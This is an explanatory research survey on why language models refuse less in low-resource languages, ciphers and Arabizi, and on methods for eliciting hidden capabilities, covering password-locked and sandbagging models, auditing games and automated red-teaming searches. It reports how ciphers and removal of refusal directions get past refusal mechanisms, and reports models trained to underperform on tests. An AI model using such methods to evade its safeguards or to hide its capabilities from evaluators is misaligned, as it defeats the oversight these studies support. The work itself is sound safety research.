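The researchers built one direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the weakest low-resource ones, including some in which the models rarely refused.

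The harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, though. They still ranked above the harmless ones but less often reached the level at which the model refuses. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, but low-resource languages required adding more of it. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often represent harm but fail to act on it, which is the last of the four explanations. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* similarly reports that requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa fail to activate a refusal mechanism that the model has.

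This evidence has an important weakness. The harmful prompts came from collections of attacks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so the direction might partly reflect differences in style and subject between the collections. Ifebi and colleagues made this shortcut harder by using closely matched pairs, and their probes still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 in all but the rarest group of languages. In the later layers, though, the probes fell almost to chance for Yoruba and Zulu. The sign of harm seems robust in moderately rare languages but less so in the rarest.

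Even when a model's activations show that a prompt is harmful, strengthening a weak signal is evidently not always enough to make the model refuse. In Amharic, Qwen2.5-7B refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, although a classifier based on its activations labelled 83.6% of the harmful prompts correctly. Adding the direction still left about half of the harmful prompts without a refusal. The model may be too poor at Amharic to write a coherent refusal, or much else.

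### A signal that seems to disappear

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, came to a much bleaker conclusion. They tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with literal translations of harmful English prompts and versions that native speakers had adapted to local culture. They calculated how much of the English signal survives in language ℓ as

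retained share = 100 × (d_English · d_ℓ) / (d_English · d_English)

The share is 100% if harmful and harmless prompts lie as far apart along the English direction as they do in English. It is zero if they do not differ along that direction, and negative if the harmful prompts score lower on average than the harmless ones. Every combination of model and language retained less than 10% except Swahili in Llama, which retained 27%. The cultural adaptations made little difference overall, so unfamiliar metaphors do not seem to be the main problem.

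Two models and two languages appear in both studies, although the Llama versions may differ. The refusal rates below come from Aziz and colleagues, and the retained shares, which are for literal translations, come from Oppong and colleagues.

| Model and language | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | English signal retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% | 27.3% |
| Llama, Amharic | 9.8% | 7.0% | −7.4% |
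| Qwen2.5, Swahili | 22.9% | 9.0% | −1.1% |
| Qwen2.5, Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | −1.2% |

Retention can be low even when separation is good. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts average 100 and 0 in English but 8 and 0 in another language. The retained share is 8%. But if scores in that language vary by just 1 or 2 points, almost every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is close to 1. A model that refuses when the score exceeds 50 would still miss all the harmful prompts in that language. This example exaggerates the downward shift that Aziz and colleagues found.

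The negative shares are harder to reconcile. If harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones, the AUC along the same direction should normally be below 0.5, but Aziz and colleagues found it well above 0.5 in every language. The results therefore conflict for Amharic in both models and for Swahili in Qwen2.5, unless the difference comes from the methods. Aziz and colleagues built their direction from ten languages rather than English alone, and for Llama they measured it at layer 10 instead of 16. Their harmful prompts were mostly blunt instructions from attack collections, while Oppong and colleagues used questions from a different benchmark. Neither team ran both measurements on the same prompts, which would settle much of this.

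Tokenizers break Amharic script into many small pieces, which may distort both sets of results. Qwen2.5's replies in Amharic often contained corrupted text. Oppong and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model would begin a reply with one of several standard refusals, and got about 1% on average. This seems much too low as an estimate of all refusals, given that Llama refused 39% of harmful Swahili prompts in the other study. Models can refuse in words that aren't on the list, or in a different language.

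### A cipher that reaches the safety mechanism too late

Frank traced the steps between detecting sensitive content and refusing by studying attention heads, small components that carry information between tokens. In three open models, one head in a middle layer acts as a gate. It responds to signs of sensitive content, and later heads amplify a signal that leads toward refusal. Frank identified the gate partly by swapping a head's activation between a sensitive prompt and a matched ordinary one, then measuring the downstream effects. No single head controls refusal. In Phi-4-mini, disabling the gate alone left 32 of 33 refusals in place, while disabling ten heads across several layers left 8.

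Frank then taught each model a letter-substitution cipher in the prompt. The detection signal for enciphered requests fell by 66% in Qwen3-8B, 70% in Gemma-2-2B and 88% in Phi-4-mini. The gate's influence on the later signal fell by 70% in Qwen and about 99% in the others. The models mostly tried to decode the text or solve it as a puzzle.

In Phi-4-mini, the signal rose above the level for harmless prompts in later layers, after the gate had acted. When Frank inserted the gate activation from the plain-text version of each request, an automated check counted 58 refusals in 120 replies, compared with none for the cipher alone. The rest of the refusal mechanism could therefore still work at least some of the time. The same kind of test produced no refusals in Qwen, but Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 requests in plain text, because the requests concerned politically sensitive topics rather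 than the usual harmful ones.

A 66% to 88% drop in the signal does not mean that the models lost that much information about harm. Qwen's score for enciphered requests fell far below its score for harmless ones in plain text, which suggests that the cipher shifts the whole scale. Measuring how well the model can still separate harmful from harmless requests would require comparing both in the same cipher. Frank leaves open whether the late rise in Phi-4-mini means that the model worked out the meaning too late or that its activity changed while it processed the cipher as a puzzle.

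This is consistent with the results for natural languages. A model learns Swahili in pretraining and may recognize a harmful word in its early layers, but it has to work out a new cipher from examples in the prompt, which may take more layers than it has before the gate. A late signal is therefore a more plausible explanation for ciphers than for languages.

The refusal mechanism may also differ between formats that a model reads well and ones it reads poorly. Bin Safi removed the Arabic refusal direction while Gemma-2-9B processed Arabizi requests, and all 17 refusals turned into compliance. Removing the English direction changed only 29% of the model's 41 refusals in Leetspeak, which it reads much better than Arabizi. The percentages are rough because there were so few requests, but some of the Leetspeak refusals must have relied on something that the English direction does not capture.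 Finding one refusal direction therefore does not reveal every way a model can refuse.

### Fewer harmful answers without more refusals

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, combined a reading test with a measure of what models do. They tested ten models that could use a tool to fetch web pages, using 296 harmful requests in seven languages. Each request came with the address of a page that would help with it. The model decided whether to fetch the page and, if it did, wrote an answer.

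On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other languages. Four commercial models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so the increase was not just a general rise in tool use. The difference between their harmless and harmful rates fell from 56.5 percentage points to 22.0, which means they were much less selective in Igbo about which requests they acted on.

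In a separate test without tools, the researchers asked each model to summarize each request's harmful goal in English. Four small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, succeeded with 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. The larger open models and the commercial ones succeeded with 60.1% to 94.7% in these languages.

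After fetching a page, the small models gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% in the four lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed at about 25% of answers, while answers that failed to do the task rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the models looked safer on the usual measure without refusing more often. For requests that the small models understood, leaving out those about copyright, the rate of harmful answers did not fall (67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages). For requests they did not understand, it fell from 63.8% to 53.7%.

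The commercial models understood more, and they gave harmful answers more often in the other languages than in English. After fetching a page, they answered harmfully 46.5% of the time in English, 60.7% in the four lower-resource languages, and 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21.3% of the English requests and 77.4% of the Igbo ones. When it did, its answers were harmful 44.4% of the time in English and 79.9% in Igbo.

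These rates are less certain in the rarer languages, where automated judges scored the answers and no native speakers checked them. The reading test and the answers also came from separate runs, so they show an association rather than a cause. Nawal and colleagues still found the same split as between the small models and Gemma-3-27B in Arabizi. Models that read a language poorly often aren't able to give a harmful answer, while models that read it well may be able to give one but not reliably refuse.

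## How hidden skills are drawn out and measured

When a model fails to restate a sentence written in Arabizi, it may be unable to read Arabizi, or the test may not have brought the skill out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define terms that distinguish these cases in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, someone testing French vocabulary may tell the model to act as a professional translator but may not give it a French-English dictionary. A capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

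Even after a hundred prompts fail to draw out a skill, a model may still have it, and one successful prompt would be enough to show that. Test results therefore give a lower bound on the model's skill. Testing more sentences with the same prompt doesn't remove this limit. If a model restates none of 60 Arabizi sentences correctly, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 5%, but only for that prompt and those settings.

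A test score is a lower bound on the model's skill only if nothing has inflated it. The model may have guessed or memorized some answers, and a tester who tries 50 prompts and reports the best result has partly selected for luck. Testers usually guard against lucky prompts by choosing the prompt on one set of sentences and reporting its score on another.

### From a plain request to reinforcement learning

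The easiest method is a plain instruction. The tester gives the model a new sentence in the format and asks it to translate the sentence into ordinary English. A correct answer is strong evidence that the model can read the format, but a wrong one may only mean that the model misunderstood the task. Irrelevant details can also affect the answer. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

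Solved examples in the prompt show the model what kind of answer the tester wants, and they can make a large difference, as they did for Gemini 1.5 Pro on nested data. But they can also teach the model what it is being tested on. A long list of Arabizi words with their Arabic equivalents would amount to the forbidden dictionary, and a good score would then show only that the model can use a dictionary.

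A model that reasons step by step can write down intermediate results, such as the letters in each group of a base64 string, and finish tasks it couldn't do in one go. Its score with reasoning may therefore overstate what it understands when it answers immediately. This matters for safety because models in Bin Safi's tests usually refused more often after decoding the request, so it helps to measure how well a model reads such text both with and without reasoning.

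Repeated sampling makes use of the randomness in a model's replies. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Repeated sampling can reveal a skill that a model uses unreliably. A model that decodes a sentence correctly 5% of the time has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. Repeated sampling is misleading when guessing is easy, because ten random guesses on a question with four options include the right answer 94% of the time.

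In supervised fine-tuning, the tester trains the model on correct demonstrations, such as encoded sentences paired with their plain versions, and then tests it on new examples. This requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or to a developer's fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning can bring out skills that no known prompt reveals, but enough training may create a skill the model didn't have.

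Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, not demonstrations. It suits reading tests well, because a program can compare each answer with the original sentence. However, the model has to get something right by chance before there is anything to reward. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the model must write a great many answers, and that much practice may teach the model new skills as well as reveal ones it already had.

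### Skills locked behind a password

To test methods for drawing out hidden skills, researchers need a model with a hidden skill they already know about. Few natural examples are available, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own. They fine-tuned a capable model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the skill of this "password-locked" model without using the password, and treated its score with the password as the ceiling.

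The four main locked skills were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and the weak model was usually Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion.

Fine-tuning needed few demonstrations. For the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because the letter of a correct option carries little information and is easy to memorize. Explanations of code mistakes improved quickly but never reached the ceiling.

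The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model surpassed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its full ability. A tester who is worse at a task than the model may therefore underestimate the model's skill, even with many demonstrations. This should be less of a problem for encodings than for Arabizi, because a program can produce perfect demonstrations of an encoding, while Arabizi has no standard spelling.

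Demonstrations from one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the locked ones. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test unusual formats, so it is unclear whether demonstrations in one encoding would bring out the ability to read another.

In one reinforcement learning method, researchers had the model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the skill for code and for explaining mistakes. It worked less well for mathematics because the model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the imitating model seldom produced correct answers. Reinforcement learning failed when the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, because there were no good answers to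 reinforce.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden skills may be harder to recover, because they may depend on context in more complicated ways than a skill locked by a password. The locked models also still attempted the task, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward. And the researchers had trained most of the locked skills to a high level, which may have made them unusually easy to recover. This last point especially concerns minor reading skills, which a model may have picked up from scattered web pages and never practised. One demonstration may be enough to unlock coding in these experiments, but it may not be enough to bring out a model's ability to read Arabizi.

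Fine-tuning may add only a shallow lock, so the researchers used a toy task to compare small models locked by fine-tuning with small models trained in the locked state from the start. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still not very much. The researchers did not try to protect their models against jailbreaks, so these models are a poor test of how well prompting works.

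### Harder locks and blind tests

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) turned this approach into a benchmark of elicitation methods. It used password-locked models and a tougher kind, circuit-broken models, in which extra training disrupts the internal activity behind the hidden skill. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden skills in the benchmark, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes it as the most widely adopted method.

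Le and colleagues showed that a different kind of steering does work on password-locked models. They start with pairs of activations, one from the model when it performs well and one from when it holds back, and take the direction v (of length 1) between the two averages. They then replace an activation h with

h − (h · v)v + t v

The second term removes the activation's component along v, and the third sets that component to t, its average value when the model performs well. Ordinary steering instead adds a fixed amount, which may be too little. In one small Qwen model, the component was −28 when the skill was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Performance stayed low until the component had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Setting it to zero recovered only 26% of the lost performance.

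Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the new method recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. On models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 94% and 99% for two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It failed on circuit-broken models, whose later layers disrupted the corrected activations again.

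The method can work with only two to five pairs of activations, but one activation in each pair must come from the model performing well. Le and colleagues used the password to get these from the password-locked models. A tester who has never seen a model read a particular format has no such activations to use. A direction from one dataset worked on others, but not when the model held back because of prompting rather than fine-tuning. The method is therefore better evidence about how these locks work than about how to search for natural skills.

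Prompting looked less promising in a blind test described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of them trained to underperform on certain tests (sandbagging), and the other team had to identify those two. Using prompts, transcripts and probes, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. The prompts included solved examples and a range of system prompts, some of them irrelevant to the tests, such as Bible verses. Some unrelated prompts raised the honest models' scores as much as the sandbagging models' scores, so a jump in score was poor evidence of a hidden skill.

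Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration recovered the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time and got the second result only after the game. But the honest models sometimes improved too, by 10 percentage points in two cases. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached almost 100%. The computer opponent always played the same way, so the single demonstration taught the models a series of moves they could copy to win.

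### A skill revealed or a skill taught

A jump after fine-tuning can thus mean either that the model already had the skill or that it has just learned it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose telling these apart by how much useful information the model absorbs from its training examples. Before the model trains on example i, let ℓᵢ be its surprise at the correct answer, measured in bits as −log₂ of the probability it gave that answer. Let L be the average surprise of the finished model on new examples. The excess description length for n examples is

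EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

Suppose a model trains on 100 questions with four options each. At first it guesses, with a surprise of 2 bits per question, and by the end it averages 0.1 bits. If the first example is enough to bring the skill out, the total surprise is 2 + 99 × 0.1 = 11.9 bits. Subtracting the total at the final level, 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits, gives an EDL of 1.9 bits. If the surprise instead falls steadily over all 100 questions, the total is 105 bits and the EDL is 95 bits. The model starts and finishes at the same level in both cases, but it needs 50 times as much information in the second.

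One example can have such a large effect because it may show the model which of several things it already knows to use. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example answer shows which is wanted. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and finds that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* also suggests that eliciting a skill takes little information. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gain from full fine-tuning, and so few parameters leave little room for new knowledge.

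Even if a model needs only a small amount of information to show a skill, that doesn't prove the skill was already there. A model that knows how Caesar ciphers work needs less than 5 bits to learn which of the 25 shifts a tester is using. Early gains may also come from learning the layout of the answers, such as giving the decoded sentence without commentary. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. The measure also depends on the training method, so comparisons should use the same method throughout.

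Another design tests what a model learns from examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced some words in ordinary test questions with unrelated words. In the reversible version, each replaced word always has the same substitute, so "school" becomes "apple" everywhere. In the irreversible version, each occurrence gets a new random substitute. The two versions alter the same words, but the model can learn the substitutions only in the reversible one. The difference in accuracy therefore estimates how much the model learned about the substitutions during the test.

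To make the comparison fairer, the researchers swapped words only with others of similar frequency, because models handle common words better. They also made it more sensitive by choosing, where possible, examples that contained the altered words from the test question, so that the model had a chance to learn them.

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate four base models were on the reversible version, with 20 solved examples in the prompt. The task in the first two datasets is to decide whether a review is positive. In the third it is to choose the best ending to a passage, and in the fourth it is to identify what a pronoun refers to.

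| Dataset (share of vocabulary replaced) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (50%) | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Amazon (60%) | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag (30%) | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande (10%) | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The models evidently learned a little of the code, but not much. On the Amazon reviews, going from 5 to 50 examples raised Llama's accuracy from 67.8% to 82.6% in the reversible version, but also from 63.1% to 72.5% in the irreversible version, where there was no code to learn. Most of the benefit of extra examples therefore came from something else, such as a clearer idea of the task. A tester who compared only the reversible version's scores with 5 and 50 examples would have credited the whole gain to deciphering.

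The difference also does not prove that the models recovered the original words. If "today" always replaces "love", a model could associate "today" with positive reviews without identifying the word it replaced. Asking the model to reproduce the original sentence would rule out this shortcut.

A tester could adapt the design to a real format such as base64. The control would be the same code with its 64-character table shuffled, and the tester would give the model the same number of solved examples for each version. If the model decoded only the standard version, it must have learned the standard table before the test, and the examples only prompted it to use what it had learned. If it decoded both equally well, the examples may have taught it the code. Fang and colleagues tested only word substitutions, so it is unclear how well this would work for encodings.

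### Refusals that hide a reading skill

Refusals complicate all of these methods. A model that refuses to decode a text gets the same score as one that can't, and *Base64Bench* left out several Claude models for this reason. UK AISI similarly notes that pass rates show how often agents fail but not why.

The simplest remedy is to test reading on harmless text with a known answer. The tester writes new sentences and, if the format has fixed rules, uses a program to convert them. The correct answer is then certain, and the model can't have memorized it. The sentences should resemble the harmful requests in length and vocabulary but contain nothing that looks sensitive.

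Developers can also prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists this as one of two common approaches to elicitation, along with fine-tuning for the specific skill. Outside testers seldom have access to a helpful-only model, and its extra or missing training could slightly change how well it reads.

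Training a model not to refuse doesn't guarantee that its hidden skills will appear, either. When Taylor and colleagues tried this on their sandbagging models, performance didn't improve, because those models gave wrong answers instead of refusing. Likewise, a model that replies off topic to a request in Arabizi might keep doing so after it is trained not to refuse.

Guidelines from METR (2024), a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, treat refusals as "spurious" failures, meaning they are easy to fix and are weak evidence of underlying ability. A tester may fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Counting refusals as successes is cautious when testing whether a model could do something dangerous, but in a reading test it could badly overstate the skill, because models sometimes refuse encoded text that they can't read. Rerunning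 the test with harmless text is safer.

### What official guidance asks for

METR distinguishes spurious failures from real ones, which have no obvious fix, and from trade-offs, where a fix for one task may cause problems in another. It recommends that testers work on all three using a development set of tasks. On the final test set, they may still correct spurious failures but not real ones. METR also suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model to see whether it finds a skill known to be there. METR wrote the guidelines mainly for autonomous capabilities and described them as informed guesses, since it had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

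UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, and groups of models that criticize one another's work. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The institute's researchers record both positive and negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. The institute applies elicitation to major risks such as cyberattacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, and its description of the protocol doesn't mention minor skills.

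The most detailed recent guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It recommends dividing test items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for refining prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score only. It also recommends that testers report how much reasoning the model did, how many attempts it had, and whether its safeguards were on. The guidance builds on a US document that was still a draft in early 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

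For a niche format, those proportions can leave too few items. With 100 Arabizi sentences, the final score might rest on 25, and a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 points. The network says the absolute size of the sets matters more than the percentages, and for encodings a program can easily generate more sentences.

The network's guidance doesn't single out minor skills. Testers who follow it define in advance what they want to measure, so somebody must already have thought of the skill. The guidance also excludes red-team testing, including tests of refusals. It would therefore cover a reading test but not a measurement of the harm gap in the same format.

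Some elicitation requirements are becoming binding on companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), these companies must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match what likely misusers could do. The standard therefore rises as methods improve.

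Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) develop a similar idea, an "evolutive elicitation standard", in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They argue that a model's absolute limit is becoming harder to find, because better tools, more computing power at the time of use and access to special data can all add to what it can do after release. They say developers should instead ask what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. This is a sensible way to decide which unusual formats to prioritise. Anyone can try base64 in a chat window within minutes, but a skill that appears only after fine-tuning is mainly a concern when outsiders can train the model. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that even under this standard, developers may not be able to anticipate everything that others will draw out.

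## How to search for skills that nobody has listed

Elicitation starts from a skill that somebody has named. A tester can measure how well a model reads Arabizi only after thinking of Arabizi. If a test uses a fixed list of formats, adding more sentences in those formats makes the scores more precise but doesn't reveal new formats.

Good results on a list of skills are also weak evidence about skills outside the list. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski work out when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. It sometimes can if the tasks are drawn at random from several environments, and the number of tests needed then depends on how much the environments differ. But tests that only observe outputs cannot, in general, establish that a rule holds without exception, even for a logic circuit of limited size, because the circuit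 might break the rule only on one input that the tester never tries.

Testing can disprove, but not prove, that a model refuses harmful requests in every format it can read, so it makes sense to spend some of the effort looking for formats that aren't on the list.

### A model that invents the tests

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one language model, the "scientist", invent test tasks for another, the "subject", to attempt. The same model can play both roles.

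In each round, the scientist sees some earlier tasks and proposes a new kind. The first tasks it sees are trivial, such as repeating a greeting. It writes the new task as a short Python program containing two examples, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answer. The program can check the answer itself when only one is right, and otherwise a judge based on GPT-4o decides. The scientist then sees how the subject did and can revise the task up to five times to correct mistakes or change the difficulty. GPT-4o then compares the task with its five nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether it is "interestingly new". Tasks that pass join the archive, along with a record of whether the subject succeeded in at least three of five attempts.

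With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter. They fell into 25 groups, including logic puzzles, musical notation, legal texts and recipes. The run cost about $450, or 34 cents for each task kept. Around 20% of proposals were still passing the filter at the end, so the search was still finding new tasks.

People recruited online judged 92.2% of the tasks they saw to be clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers mostly matched those of an automatic judge, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that the judge accepted, and 1 would be perfect agreement. The judge accepted slightly too many answers, and it agreed with people less on tasks they rated very difficult. GPT-4o's success rate fell steeply as tasks got harder when people scored the answers, but it hardly changed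 when the judge scored them. The automatic scores are therefore least reliable on difficult tasks, where an unexpected success would be most interesting.

Some of the failures are easy to check. GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12 when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. It gave eight symbols when asked for the next three in a pattern.

The surprising successes are less convincing. The main one is a logic puzzle about five houses, which Lu and colleagues describe as a new variant with 17 clues that they could not find online. The version in their appendix has 15 clues, and these match the "zebra puzzle" that *Life International* magazine printed in 1962, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer. In another success, GPT-4o described a solid from its front, side and top views. But the solid seems to be 7 units tall in the front view and only 5 in the side view, so the judge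 may have accepted an answer to an impossible task.

The system also could not pick out its own discoveries. When the researchers asked people to mark surprising tasks, people marked about 37% of the tasks, too many to be useful. GPT-4o's predictions of what people would find surprising didn't match the researchers' own views, so the researchers chose the examples by hand. A red team using this method would get a long list of tasks with little effort but would still have to decide which ones mattered.

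The tasks found depend heavily on which model acts as the scientist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented tasks for GPT-4o, 2,873 passed the filter, in 46 groups, and many were about topics such as quantum-inspired biology and alien languages. Three shorter runs with GPT-4o in both roles produced collections similar to one another. Lu and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the method captures a stable "signature" of the subject. It could equally mean that GPT-4o repeatedly generates the same ideas as scientist, and the different results with Claude in that role suggest that this is at least part of the explanation.

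Neither scientist model produced many tasks about reading unusual formats. None of GPT-4o's 25 task groups is about encodings or scripts. Two of Claude's 46 groups (55 tasks in total) are about cryptographic systems, but the group names suggest that the tasks are more about designing and analysing such systems than reading text. A tester interested in formats would probably have to ask the scientist model for new ways of writing a sentence instead of new tasks in general.

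*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) has a model generate task families, sometimes asking for a completely new one and sometimes for a harder variant of an earlier one. The same two requests could also work for formats. Asking for a harder variant might lead from a Caesar cipher to a more complicated cipher, and asking for something completely new might lead from ciphers to musical notation.

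### Choosing the next test

Testing thousands of skills one by one takes a lot of work, since each may need dozens or hundreds of questions. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) try to reduce that work with active learning, which uses the results so far to choose the next test. They call their method Active Learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE).

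ACE starts with a subject such as mathematics. A scientist model divides the subject into areas, such as algebra, and each area into skills, such as solving linear equations. It then writes questions for each skill. Another program turns each skill's description into a list of 512 numbers, and similar descriptions get similar lists. A further step compresses each list to two numbers, which give the skill's position on a map.

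The method assumes that a model will do about equally well on skills that are close together. It can then estimate scores for untested skills with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each point both a predicted score and a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The expected similarity between the scores at two points x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

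where s² is the variance before any testing and ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. After some tests, the variance at an untested point x is

V(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

Here kₓ lists the similarities between x and each tested point, K is the table of similarities among the tested points, σ² is the noise in the scores, and I is the identity matrix. The simplest rule is to test the skill with the largest V(x) next.

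Suppose a tester has measured only how well a model reads base64. With s and ℓ both equal to 1 and no noise, the formula reduces to V = 1 − exp(−d²), where d is the distance from base64. If hexadecimal lies 0.5 away, its variance is 0.22. If Arabizi lies 2 away, its variance is 0.98, close to the value of 1 it would have before any testing. The tester should therefore try Arabizi next.

An alternative rule is to test the skill whose result would most reduce the average variance across the remaining skills. This avoids wasting tests on isolated skills at the edge of the map, which may be very uncertain but reveal little about the others.

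Afkanpour and colleagues tried both rules by testing o3-mini on 78 mathematical skills, for which OpenAI's o4-mini had written 8,529 questions. They chose tests from half of the skills and checked the predictions on the other half. Errors in the predicted scores fell at a similar pace under both rules, but the alternative rule reduced the uncertainty faster.

Testing 20 of the 78 skills would take about 2,200 questions instead of 8,529, since each skill has 109 questions on average. The number of skills a tester can safely skip depends on how accurate the predictions have to be. An experiment with only 39 skills to choose from is too small to show how much testing could be avoided with thousands of skills.

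ACE also has a limitation for finding hidden skills. The formula for V(x) uses the positions of the tested skills but not their scores, so as long as s, ℓ and σ stay fixed, a surprising score in one place doesn't lead to more tests there. The rule spreads tests evenly over the map, which is useful for getting an accurate overall picture but not for finding exceptions. To find what a model is unusually good at, Afkanpour and colleagues suggest using the upper confidence bound instead, which picks points where the predicted score plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest.

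The assumption that nearby skills have similar scores is also doubtful for formats. Bold mathematical letters and lookalike letters from other alphabets would have similar descriptions. But Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's harm gap disappeared completely only with the lookalike letters, so a prediction based on one format would have been wrong about the other.

Mapping tasks by what they demand might work better than mapping them by their descriptions. ADeLe, described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, rates any task on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. It then uses a model's results to build a profile of the model's abilities. For formats, comparable dimensions might include the number of decoding steps and the distance between related characters.

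In these experiments, the active-learning part of ACE only chose among skills that the scientist had already proposed. A tester can use it to choose which format to try next, but not to add new formats to the list. Afkanpour and colleagues plan to generate new skills during the search, which would require turning an empty spot on the map into a written description.

### Keeping the most serious result in every cell

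Quality-diversity search looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. In *Manifold of Failure*, published in February 2026, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues used it to map where models give harmful answers. The algorithm they used, MAP-Elites, divides the space of possible requests into a grid and keeps the most serious result it finds in each cell.

The grid is 25 by 25, or 625 cells. One axis measures how indirect a request is, and the other how much authority the user claims. A language model rates each request on both axes to place it in a cell. Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rate the reply for ten kinds of harm, and the highest rating becomes the reply's score, from 0 to 1.

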